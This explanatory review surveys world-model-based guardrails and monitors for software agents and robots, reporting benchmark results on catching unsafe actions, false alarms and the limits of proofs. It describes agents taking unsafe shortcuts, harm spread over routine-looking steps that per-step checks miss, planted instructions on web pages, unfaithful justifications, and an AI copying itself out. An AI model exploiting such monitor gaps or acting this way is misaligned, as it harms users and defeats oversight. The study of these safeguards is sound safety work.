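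On WASP, a benchmark of web tasks in which some pages contain planted instructions, an agent complied with the policies in 97.6% of tasks with SafePred and 54.8% without it. It also completed more tasks with SafePred. However, prediction explains only part of the improvement, since a guardrail that judged actions without predicting their outcomes reached 92.9% compliance. In labelling individual steps as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time with 4.5% false alarms, and the other guardrail 89.5% with 5.2%. Prediction should matter most on tasks where harm is delayed. On these tasks, SafePred raised compliance from 93.2% to 100% and the other guardrail left it unchanged, but the difference amounts to about three tasks.

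Asking a large language model for a forecast before every step is slow. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured 7 to 19 seconds per check for SafePred and about 0.025 seconds for its own system. That system summarises the run so far in a latent state and predicts the next latent state after the proposed action. From this it computes two scores, one for immediate harm and one for drift towards harm over the run. The second score is meant for cases where each step looks routine but the steps together do harm, such as when an agent leaks an internal file by finding it, moving it to a workspace folder and then creating a public link to it.

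DreamGuard blocks an action if the score for immediate harm is high, and holds it if the combined evidence is high. Lin and colleagues set the threshold for holding by recording the highest score in each of a set of safe runs and choosing a value that only a small target share of runs would exceed. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5%, the threshold would be the 95th-lowest score. About 5% of new safe runs of the same kind should then set off an alarm, but the rate may differ for other kinds of run. Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated DreamGuard on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, and kept the same thresholds on three others.

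| Benchmark | DreamGuard: unsafe runs caught | DreamGuard: false alarms | SafePred: unsafe runs caught | SafePred: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |

The SafetyDrift figures are consistent with a test set of 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, so the 3.7% false-alarm rate probably reflects a single false alarm. SafePred did far worse here than in its own paper. The tasks and measures differ, and a competing team ran the test, but the gap is still a reason not to assume that figures from one benchmark will hold on another. If only 1 run in 1,000 were unsafe, about 2.5% of DreamGuard's alarms would be correct at its SafetyDrift rates, and 0.3% at its AgentDojo rates.

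Lin and colleagues also tested a version of DreamGuard that scored the current state instead of the predicted one. On ASSE-Security it caught about as many unsafe runs, but its false-alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 25.4%. This is fairly direct evidence that predicting the next state helps. The prediction is a latent state, though, so a person reviewing an alarm sees only a score.

### Good verdicts on single actions may not make tasks safer

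*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested guardrails without a world model on ordinary requests that have a tempting unsafe shortcut. For example, an agent asked to clear a user's YouTube history could delete the entire browsing history. The best guardrail judged 79.9% of 324 individual actions correctly, but only 50% of those taken from tasks with such shortcuts. When it supervised an agent through 45 of these tasks, unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15 and safe ones stayed at 28. A forecast of exactly which entries a click would delete might have helped, but the study didn't test one.

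*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how much forecasts contribute. Four agents did digital office work and simulated household tasks. In one setting, the agents could ask a world model for a forecast but were free to ignore it. On the office tasks, they asked in 25% to 47% of runs, and their safety scores changed by −3.4 to +2.6 points. In another setting, a gate checked each eligible action and blocked it if the forecast was bad. The table compares this gate with no forecasts. The office scores run from 0 to 100, and the last column shows the share of household tasks that an agent completed with confirmed safety.

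| Agent | Office safety | Office task completion | Safe household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Blocking made all four agents safer on office tasks, but only one of them safer on household tasks. It used 6.3 times as many tokens as running the agents without forecasts on the office tasks, and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks. In these tests, each agent's own model also made the forecasts. When Zhao and colleagues used a different model to make the Qwen agent's forecasts, the tradeoff between safety and task completion remained.

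In a further test, the Qwen agent received altered forecasts. Replacing the content with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points and lowered task completion by 10.5. Reversing the forecasts gave a safety score of 90.1 and a completion score of 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without the completion score. Some of the benefit of a guardrail evidently comes from interrupting the agent, whatever the forecast contains.

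In a final variant, the check ran each proposed action in a sandboxed copy of the environment instead of predicting its result. This should be close to a perfect one-step model, but the safety score was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 with learned forecasts. The remaining violations came later in the run, after steps that had passed the check. Better one-step accuracy would therefore have helped this agent little. Forecasts further ahead might help more, but they were less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on recorded runs, several missed many more of the risky actions beyond the first step, even where their overall accuracy stayed fairly steady. Most actions are safe, so a model can miss many dangerous ones and still be accurate overall.

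### Safety filters for robots

A robot's check has to intervene before harm becomes unavoidable, which may be well before anything goes wrong. *Reachability analysis* works out when that is. In simplified form, it computes

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $z$ is the latent state and $f$ is the world model. The margin $\ell(z)$ is positive in safe states and negative in failures. $V(z)$ is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Suppose the vase is 0.4 metres ahead and the robot needs 0.5 metres to stop. The margin is still positive, but $V$ is already negative because no action can prevent the collision. A safety filter allows an action if $V$ stays positive in the predicted next state, and otherwise substitutes the safest action.

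*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applied such a filter to a robot arm handling an open bag of sweets, to prevent spills. People labelled the failures in 1,300 recordings, 1,000 of which showed random movements. The same filter checked the actions of a human operator and two learned policies, one strong and one weak. A separate world model can therefore serve policies that didn't collect its data, at least on one narrow task. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user change the filter's rule by showing it an image of objects in a forbidden area. A robot arm sweeping a table then has to keep the objects out of that area.

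Such filters are least reliable in unfamiliar situations. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the model predicted that a robot close to failure would teleport to safety, so the filter would not intervene. Filters built on such forecasts can miss even kinds of failure found in the training data. The obvious fix is to treat uncertain predictions as dangerous, but a penalty on uncertainty raised the collision rate in Wang's experiments.

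Some monitors read the policy's own activations instead of using a world model. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), the best monitor for a task at a stove caught 8 of 11 failures on a real robot, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt. It raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts, but with so few attempts the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 50%. In a task with cups, a monitor caught 8 of 14 failures. It missed all four attempts that failed at the first cup, because they ended before the robot reached any state it had learned to recognise. A monitor like this can use information inside the policy, but it is specific to that policy and can't show what a different action would lead to.

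*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines evidence from two networks. One recognises failure in the current image, and the other predicts how the proposed action will change the risk.

Even a monitor that detects 95% of failures is useless if its warnings come too late to act on. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore restores the robot to the moment of an alarm, tries different responses and measures how much each one hinders the task. It argues that a monitor should be judged together with the interventions it triggers.

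### Scientist AI: a predictor without goals

Most guardrails for software agents rely on language models trained on human text and human approval. Such a model might bias its forecasts to please the person asking. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a predictor without goals, to avoid this. It consists of a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses these theories to answer questions. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and the system would reject the action if that probability was too high.

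Both parts keep track of uncertainty. Instead of relying on the single best theory, the inference machine averages over theories $T$, weighted by how well each one fits the data $D$:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\; P(\text{harm} \mid a, T)$$

Suppose that, given the data, the theory that the left passage is safe has a probability of 90% and implies a 1% chance of breaking something. The other theory, that a vase usually stands there, has a probability of 10% and implies a 90% chance of breakage. The more probable theory alone gives a risk of 1%, but weighting both theories by their probabilities gives 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 90% = 9.9%. This averaging only helps if at least one of the theories includes the vase.

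Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea. The 2026 proof by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues supports the claim that such a system could lack goals, but it doesn't establish how many harmful actions the predictor would catch. The base-rate problem affects the predictor as much as any other check.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can bring about what it predicts. A published 5% chance of a bank run might keep customers calm enough that the chance really is 5%, while a published 90% chance might cause a panic that makes 90% correct. Since both forecasts would be accurate, training for accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the predictor will give, and a predictor with a stake in the outcome could choose between them.

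The usual reply is to ask a counterfactual question, such as how likely the run would be if nobody saw the forecast. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to train a predictor on such questions. A random process hides some of the predictor's answers from everyone, and only the hidden answers count towards its score, so people's reactions to an answer can't affect the score. But the answers describe what would happen if nobody read them, so they may be less accurate when people do.

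Checking an action also requires a counterfactual forecast of what would happen if the agent took it. Correlations in a log are not enough to make this forecast, as Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*.

Using a check also changes the data. Blocked actions have no outcome, so nobody finds out whether the alarm was right. *Towards Safe World Models* describes another problem with actions that a shield replaces. Suppose the robot proposes to turn left, the shield makes it turn right, and the vase survives. If the log pairs the proposed action with the outcome, a model retrained on it will learn that turning left is safe for the vase. Engineers can prevent this by recording both the proposed and executed actions.

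### Guaranteed Safe AI: a proof relative to a model

Guaranteed Safe AI is a more ambitious approach that aims to prove a system is safe instead of testing how often a check catches harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes its three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

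This is easy in the robot's hall, where four positions and two conditions of the vase give a verifier only eight states to check. It can prove that "always right" never breaks the vase and find the move where "always left" does. But a world with 50 yes-or-no variables already has about 10¹⁵ states. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that this growth in the number of states was one reason for developing run-time monitoring. Monitoring scales much better, but its guarantees are weaker because it detects an error only once the policy is running.

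The proof is also only as good as the world model. If the model puts at most a share $\delta$ of the probability on wrong next states at each step, then over $H$ steps

$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{harm}) \le P_{\text{model}}(\text{harm}) + H\delta$$

If the verifier proves that the chance of harm over 1,000 steps is at most 0.01%, and $\delta$ is also 0.01%, the real chance could still be as high as 10%. If the model leaves out the vase, even a correct proof guarantees nothing about it.

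A world model may not have to be as detailed as the world to check narrow properties. To prove that an AI system never copies itself to an outside computer, or never communicates except through an approved channel, engineers mainly need a model of the hardware, software and network connections. Sceptics respond that ordinary software analysis can already verify some such properties, and that a world model would add most where those tools fail. In those cases, it might have to predict events about as well as the agent does. Some useful cases lie in between, such as proving that a drug designed by an AI isn't toxic. That would take a much better model of the human body than anyone has, but no model of the economy or the weather.

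The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up the approach in 2024 with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. Under the original plan, AI systems would help experts write the world models and specifications. A "gatekeeper" would use these models and specifications to check other AI systems in limited settings such as energy networks.

### When the agent knows more than the model

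A capable agent may understand its environment better than the model that checks it. For example, the agent might know that a command will delete a backup, while the model predicts no change. One possible remedy is to extract a world model from the agent, as P-learning did for a simulated arm. But an agent's knowledge of rare accidents is hard to infer from its choices. The extracted model may also repeat the agent's mistakes, which would make the check less independent.

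Another remedy is to make the agent justify its actions, and to block any action it can't justify in terms the checker can evaluate. Checking a proof or a chain of evidence is often easier than finding one, so a checker with less knowledge than the agent can still reject a bad argument. The system would also block some of the agent's best ideas, and it would block more of them as the gap in knowledge between the agent and the checker grows. Language models can also give explanations that omit the real reason for an answer, so the checker must be able to verify a justification without trusting the agent.

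### Trust in forecasts, and tests that could justify it

People may trust a confident forecast too much. Stanford HAI warns that world models used for intelligence and decision support may make uncertain forecasts look more precise than they are. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar in software agents. In one run, an agent received a forecast of zero risk and carried out its planned action without further checks.

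Passing the check justifies some reassurance, because in the base-rate example it lowers the share of harmful actions from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500 (10 of the 94,915 that pass). That rate may be low enough when the harm is a misplaced file, but not when it is an injury. Developers can limit excessive trust by showing reviewers several possible outcomes instead of one, along with the model's past errors on similar actions. They can also occasionally add known harmful actions to the queue to measure whether reviewers still catch them.

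People need good tests to know how much to trust a world model, but Stanford HAI's July 2026 brief found no benchmark adequate for safety-critical use. Newer benchmarks test physical common sense or usefulness for robots, but a model can score well on them despite weak physical reasoning. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), Fei-Fei Li adds that leading models now get nearly perfect scores on simulated tasks, although their real-world reliability remains limited.

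The brief also warns against training and testing a system in the same model. If the model underestimates how slippery wet roads are, a car trained in it will learn to drive too fast in the rain and still pass its test. Stanford HAI therefore wants independent evaluators, and wants someone other than the developer to choose the test conditions. It recommends that regulators continue to require rigorous field testing until better methods exist.

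The October 2026 survey *Towards Safe World Models*, which draws on 163 works, reaches a similar conclusion. None of the evaluation resources it examined covers the whole path from the model's internal state to the ranking of possible actions, physical harm, timely intervention and rollback after a bad update. Most studies test only one version of a system, but updating the model can simultaneously change its forecasts, the right alarm threshold and the backup's ability to take over. The survey also notes that deliberate manipulation of a model's data or inputs requires separate tests.

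The survey recommends testing the forecasts themselves by evaluating the same set of possible actions, from the same starting situation, in both the world model and an independent simulator or controlled test site. Evaluators would then count how often the model rates a dangerous action as safe, and how often it rates a safe one as dangerous. The survey presents this as a proposal, since it is not yet an established standard.
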